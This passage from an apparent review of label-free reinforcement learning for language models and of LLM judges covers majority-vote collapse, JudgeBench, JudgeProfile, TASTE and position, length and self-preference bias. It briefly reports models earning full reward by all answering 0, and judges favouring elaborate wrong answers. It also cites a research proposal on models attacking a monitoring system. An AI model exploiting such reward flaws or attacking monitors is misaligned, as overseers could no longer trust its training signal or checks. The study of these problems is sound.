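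$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}\left(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right),$$

where $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The reward is high when the model's predictions are far from this uniform distribution.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared self-certainty and majority voting with true labels, training small Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems in mathematics or science. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting gave lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pretraining on about a trillion tokens of mathematical text.

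Majority voting can fail, as it did with Qwen2.5-3B. On science questions, the model improved for a while and then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it was giving 0 as its final answer to unrelated problems. In one, it correctly worked out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose and then answered 0. Since all the sampled answers agreed, each received the full reward. As with J1's verdicts, equal rewards within a group cancel out, so the reward does nothing to correct the model.

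Reinforcement learning with majority voting improved a Llama base model that had first been trained on worked solutions with full reasoning, but not the same model trained on final solutions without the reasoning. The improvement was larger when the model had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. But Rahman and colleagues kept only worked solutions with correct final answers, about 43,500 of them, so true labels had shaped the model before the label-free training began.

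He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, likewise found that accuracy rose and then fell under every reward of this kind they tested. The timing of this collapse depended more on the starting model than on the training settings. They argue that all these rewards sharpen the model's initial preferences, which helps only if its confident answers tend to be correct. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also links collapse to the number of training problems, and traces it to a direction of change in the model's parameters that many problems share. In experiments with a small Transformer, removing that direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

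### Why wrong votes can still help

A majority vote cannot correct the model on a question that it usually gets wrong, yet training on majority votes can improve accuracy on new questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at a whole batch of questions. All questions change the same parameters, so the result of training depends on the sum of their updates. If wrong labels push in unrelated directions, their combined effect grows only with the square root of the batch size, while the useful signal that the questions share grows in proportion to the batch size. With 256 questions, unrelated errors add up to about 16 times the size of a single error, while the shared signal adds up to 256 times its size for a single question.

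Wilson and colleagues found that, at the start of training, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the one from true labels, within measurement error, for five Qwen and Llama models. They then reversed about 20% of the true rewards for a Qwen3 model. Random reversals left the update's direction intact, but reversing the same share by a rule that favoured short wrong answers over long correct ones reduced its cosine with the true-label update to 0.29.

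This result helps explain why judges are easier to exploit than votes. A judge that favors a certain style of answer makes the same kind of mistake on every question, so its errors add up. In these tests, a trained reward model and the self-certainty reward both deviated measurably from the true direction. The reward model's cosine was still 0.98, however, so a good direction at the start is weak evidence of what happens after long training.

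The two kinds of training were also not equivalent, despite the agreement between votes and true labels. After 20 steps with Qwen3-4B-Base, majority voting had raised the accuracy of single answers on the MATH-500 benchmark by 24 points, compared with 26 for true labels. But the accuracy of a vote over 64 answers rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority voting, while it reached 84.5% with true labels. Majority voting mostly taught the model to give its most common answer more reliably. Twenty steps is a short run, and the errors were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

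Fixing the labels in advance is one way to stop the model from earning rewards by changing the majority answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that labels fixed by the untrained model's majority votes kept training stable and gave about the same performance as labels updated during training. However, Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels produced far less of the useful update, even though they were nearly as accurate as updated ones.

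### Combining a few true labels with many votes

The alternative is to mix in some true answers, as Rentschler and Roberts did. In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks. Training on 1,000 problems with true answers gave an average of about 39.4%, slightly above the 38.3% from the best label-free method, which was trained on 45,000 problems.

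Adding 3,000 unlabeled problems with a confidence-based reward to those 1,000 raised the average by only 0.6 points. TraPO instead selects which unlabeled problems to use. It tracks how the model's success rate on each labeled problem changes during training and, for each unlabeled problem, how often the model's answers match the majority answer. Of the unlabeled problems, it trains only on those whose curves resemble those of the labeled problems, assuming that their majority answers are more likely to be right. TraPO reached 42.6% with the same 4,000 problems, so the true answers contributed more when they also helped decide which of the model's own labels to trust.

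## How judges do on checkable answers and on expert judgment

Zhou could count a judge's mistakes because arithmetic problems have an answer key. Benchmarks do this for many judges at once, with labels that come either from a program that checked which of two answers is correct or from a person's preference. By late 2026, the best judges picked the correct answer in more than 90% of pairs on a well-known benchmark with program-checked labels, but agreed with people on at most about two thirds of pairs in two difficult benchmarks of human preferences.

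### JudgeBench

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) wanted the labels in *JudgeBench* not to depend on taste. They argue that a judge should first check whether an answer addresses the request, then whether it is correct, and should consider style only if both answers pass. If a user asks for the capital of Spain, the incorrect answer "Barcelona" is therefore better than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question.

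The researchers started with hard questions that had known answers, taken from college-level exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and an automatic checker graded the answers. The researchers kept only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and paired the two. Because the checker sometimes rejected correct answers for their formatting, they also had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers and dropped those on which it disagreed with the checker. This left 350 pairs, of which 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding.

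The same model wrote both answers in each pair, so a judge cannot pick the winner by recognizing a stronger model's style. The pairs are also designed to be hard, since a model that answers a question correctly only sometimes will probably do poorly at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Each judge sees every pair in both orders. It gets credit only if it picks the correct answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with one that had it write its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%. Tan and colleagues concluded that many strong models did only slightly better than random guessing.

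That comparison slightly understates the judges' ability. A judge that guesses at random each time it sees a pair, and never declares a tie, picks the correct answer both times in only 25% of pairs. A judge that always picks the first answer scores zero. Chance level is 50% only for a judge that keeps the same choice when the order changes. GPT-4o had some ability to find the correct answer, but it was much too unreliable to serve as an answer key.

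The same scoring rule complicates comparisons with reward models. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, while the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.9% as a written judge. But the reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers cannot change its verdict, and guessing would give it 50%. This difference may explain part of the 21-point gap. On coding, four of the five reward models tested scored exactly 50%.

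Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the problems themselves. Overall, the models judged about as well as they solved, but this varied by subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the coding problems but judged only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the mathematics problems and judged 75.0% of the mathematics pairs correctly. In mathematics, a judge can compare its own number with the one in a candidate answer, but having written a working program does not make it easy to find the bug in a different program.

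These scores are out of date. A revised version of the paper included OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which scored 80.9% at its highest effort setting.

### The same judges on human preferences

The most useful recent comparison is *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 models on pairs from 17 datasets. These include JudgeBench and Arena-Expert, a dataset from LMArena, the company that collects votes on competing models' answers. *JudgeProfile* records the Arena-Expert labels only as human preferences, so despite the dataset's name, a high score on it would not necessarily mean agreement with experts.

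For each judge and dataset, the paper gives two accuracies with an arrow between them, and it is easy to misread them as before and after training. The language model is the same in both. The first figure is the accuracy of its ordinary verdicts. For the second, Cao and colleagues also had the judge compare the two answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy and warmth. They then predicted the better answer from these comparisons:

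$$P(A \text{ is better}) = \sigma\left(b + \sum_{k=1}^{87} w_k d_k\right).$$

Here $d_k$ is $+1$ if the judge finds more of attribute $k$ in answer A in both orders, $-1$ if it finds more in B in both orders, and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$ to three quarters of each dataset's labels and tested on the rest. The second figure therefore depends on the dataset's own labels, so only the first measures the judge unaided. The table gives the first figure for five of the judges.

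| Judge | JudgeBench | Arena-Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.5% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.9% | 63.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.3% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.2% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4% | 61.9% |
| Average of all 21 judges | 73.2% | 59.6% |

Only Kimi K3 and Qwen3.6-27B scored above 90% on JudgeBench, and the highest score on Arena-Expert was Gemma's 66.4%. Kimi K3 has about 700 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-4B and was 12 points better at finding the correct answer, but it was no better at predicting human votes.

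The JudgeBench figures are not directly comparable with the older ones. Cao and colleagues collected each overall verdict with the responses in only one order, so guessing scores 50%, and a judge isn't penalized if reversing the order would have changed its verdict. They also tested on 154 pairs from a larger, 617-pair version of the benchmark. Kimi K3's margin of error, about four points, is small enough to show clearly that judges have improved since 2024, but too large to show which judge is best.

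Low agreement on Arena-Expert may reflect disagreement among voters rather than bad judges. If 65% of voters would prefer answer A in every pair, the best possible judge would always pick A and would agree with a randomly chosen voter only 65% of the time. Cao and colleagues do not report how often two voters agree on the same Arena-Expert pair, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

On human votes from MT-Bench, the refitted weights raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 78.5%, which suggests that those voters had stable priorities that the judges did not share. On Arena-Expert, the gain was only 0.6 points. Either the votes there are noisy, or the voters' priorities change from question to question in ways that one set of weights cannot capture.

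On JudgeBench, the weights lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points, and Kimi K3's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. With 463 training pairs and 87 weights, some overfitting is likely. Accuracy may also fall because a weighted sum of impressions replaces the verdict of a judge that has worked out the right answer.

### Why judges disagree with one another

Cao and colleagues propose that judges mostly agree on the attributes of two answers but weigh those attributes differently. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout routines. All of them rated one routine more specific, and every judge with a stable verdict on insightfulness rated the other more insightful.

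The fitted weights support this. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gives empathy more weight than correctness. If judges differ only in such priorities, a developer can adapt one to a new audience with a modest number of labels. Refitting the weights raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 72.0% across the 17 datasets.

The 85.9% figure overstates agreement, however, because it includes an attribute comparison only when each judge gave the same definite answer in both orders, which happened for 22% of the possible comparisons. It also leaves out the two judges with the worst position bias. When the researchers used a single order for the attributes, as they had for the overall verdicts, agreement fell to 69.5%. Agreement was also much lower on the attributes that matter most for checkable questions, even with the same filter. With all 21 judges included, it was 66.0% for the correctness of the final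 answer and 64.2% for factual accuracy. On those questions, judges that disagree often do assess these attributes differently, and at least one of them is wrong.

### TASTE: predicting what safety researchers prefer

Some judgments require expertise and have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. One proposal is to measure whether a model becomes better at attacking a monitoring system when it can observe that system from inside, including its delays.

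Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A pair of proposals entered the benchmark if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart, and that researcher's preference became the label. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs, because without a limit a single proposal would have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs.

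The result was 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. To estimate human accuracy, Baig and colleagues compared the labels with scores from the two researchers who had assessed the same question but had not talked to the labeler. These scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. The others ranged down to 41%, and none could be distinguished from guessing.

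With 92 pairs, a judge whose preferences are unrelated to the labels will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases. Fable 5 is at the edge of that range. It is also the best of 19 judges, and if 19 judges had preferences unrelated to the labels and to each other, the best would be expected to score about 60%. The repeated use of the same proposals adds to the uncertainty. In Fable 5's favor, its score rose from 48% to 60% as it was given more room to reason, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. But both ways of scoring use the same 92 pairs, so chance agreement with these labels could have raised the score in both.

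The human figure of 77% is also uncertain. It is based on 85 pairs, which gives a margin of about nine points either way, and it excludes ties. The gap between humans and the typical model is too large to be explained by these uncertainties, but they make the ranking of models that score between 45% and 60% unreliable.

A score below 50% is hard to interpret for the same reason. If a model stayed well below chance on several hundred new pairs, its preferences would be useful, because a developer could reverse them. The model would have learned to detect qualities that researchers care about but to score them in the wrong direction.

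### What agreement means when experts disagree

Before the filtering, the researchers' initial preferences between proposals for the same question matched those of the other pair of researchers only 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments that were both revised after discussion and made with strong confidence. Requiring a gap of two points raised it to 83%, but fewer than 20 pairs of proposals remained, so the benchmark also compares proposals written for different questions.

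The filtering is reasonable, since a test needs labels that other people would confirm. But the 77% measures agreement only on the clearest cases, so it is weak evidence of how well one researcher's opinion predicts another's in general.

Recordings of the discussions show where the disagreements came from. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. More care or time could fix most of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would still work on other models. Experiments could eventually settle some of those. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. A model that disagrees with the label on such a pair may just weight these qualities differently, like the judges with different attribute weights.

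The researchers also had only 90 minutes for 15 proposals in the individual stage, or six minutes each, including comments. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

Some of the models' errors look like real failures to follow the criteria. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question. When both proposals answered the same question, this consideration still drove 42% of the models' verdicts, judging by their written justifications. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, but there are only 18 such pairs, so the gain is about three pairs per model.

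Research judgment can also be tested against results instead of opinions. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed a baseline made up of the best human expert on each task, and was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is compatible with TASTE, because a model that runs experiments finds out when it was wrong and can change course, while a judge of proposals gets no feedback. But it suggests that a model that agrees poorly with experts about proposals does not necessarily have poor research judgment in general.

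### Position, length and self-preference

Biases unrelated to quality are a problem for all these tests. The best known is position bias, a tendency to favor an answer because it comes first or second. In TASTE, swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Two small judges in JudgeProfile, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, chose the second answer in about 80% of attribute comparisons, regardless of which answer it was.

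Averaging a judge's probabilities over both answer orders can recover a preference that position bias hides. Suppose that a judge's log-odds in favor of answer A are $s + b$ when A comes first and $s - b$ when it comes second, where $s$ is the judge's preference for A apart from position and $b$ is the effect of position. With $s = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the judge gives A a probability of 0.82 in first place and 0.38 in second, so its two verdicts contradict each other. JudgeBench would count this as an error, and a developer filtering training pairs would discard the pair. The average of the two probabilities is 0.60, a slight preference for A.

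Swapping the order and comparing verdicts detects position bias, while averaging the probabilities over both orders largely cancels it. The remaining term, $s$, can still be wrong. In TASTE, the models whose verdicts changed most often when the order was swapped also tended to score worst, even though the scores already averaged over both orders. This is probably because position easily changes the verdict of a judge with only a weak preference, and canceling the bias does not make that preference more accurate.

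Swapping the order of the answers does not correct length bias, because the longer answer is longer in either position. Cao and colleagues tested 21 judges on pairs from RM-Bench in which the correct answer is plain and the wrong one is more elaborate and heavily formatted. The judges averaged 65.1%. Kimi K3 reached 83.6% and Gemma 3 27B scored 46.9%, while Mistral Small 24B scored only 29.7%, which means it usually preferred the elaborate wrong answer. Fully separating bias from inability would also require pairs for the same questions in which the correct answer is elaborate and the wrong one is plain.

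Refitting the attribute weights raised the average on these pairs to 94.4%, but the plain answer is always the correct one here, so the formula only had to penalize elaboration. The same weights would lower accuracy on Nectar, another dataset, where the preferred answers tend to be more verbose. Correcting for length requires labels, or at least someone to decide how much length should count.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor text it wrote. Swapping the order of the two texts doesn't remove this bias either, since the author stays the same. JudgeBench and TASTE avoid the problem by taking both texts in a pair from one model, so authorship cannot decide the verdict. For the same reason, neither can measure how strong the bias is. Measuring it would require pairs of known quality by different authors, to test whether a judge wrongly prefers its own text more often than other judges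 wrongly prefer that same text.

On JudgeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 64.3% on pairs of GPT-4o's answers to 44.8% on pairs of its own. The questions in the second set had been selected because Claude sometimes got them wrong, so they were harder for it to judge. Self-preference doesn't explain the drop, because Claude had written both answers in each pair.

Averaging the verdicts of several judges reduces biases that point in different directions. For example, a mixed panel may be roughly fair even if each judge favors its own developer's model. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for long answers. The three model families in Zhou's panel similarly accepted many of the same wrong answers.

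### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Judge-aware ranking models, which appeared in 2026, go a step beyond averaging. They estimate how reliable each judge is from the verdicts alone and give better judges more influence. In a simple version, every model being ranked has a quality $\theta_i$ and every judge a reliability $\gamma_k$, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \sigma\left(\gamma_k(\theta_i - \theta_j)\right).$$

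A judge with reliability $\gamma_k = 0$ guesses at random, and the higher $\gamma_k$ is, the more closely the judge's verdicts follow the ranking. Fitting the model finds the output qualities and judge reliabilities that make the recorded verdicts most probable. If most judges agree on an order and one judge's verdicts look random, that judge gets a low reliability and its votes hardly affect the result. This weighting improves on counting votes equally when judges make unrelated mistakes.

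The formula contains only the product of reliability and quality difference, so flipping the sign of every $\gamma_k$ and every $\theta_i$ doesn't change its value. The method therefore has to assume that the judges are better than chance on the whole.

Shared errors are a worse problem, because no such assumption removes them. Suppose that every judge adds a bonus $c\,\ell_i$ for the typical length $\ell_i$ of a model's answers. The verdicts then fit the formula perfectly with qualities $\theta_i + c\,\ell_i$. The data can't distinguish a better model from one that writes longer answers, and collecting more verdicts only gives a more precise estimate of $\theta_i + c\,\ell_i$, not of $\theta_i$.

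The fit may even penalize an accurate judge. Suppose model A is better than model B by 1, but nine of ten judges add 1.5 to B because its answers are longer. Those nine see B ahead by 0.5 and prefer it 62% of the time. The tenth judge ignores length and prefers A 73% of the time. The fit ranks B above A, and if it gives the nine a reliability of 1, it gives the tenth $-2$. A version that allows only positive reliabilities would reduce the tenth judge's influence to about zero. A few comparisons with known answers, in which the longer answer is worse, would show which judge to trust.
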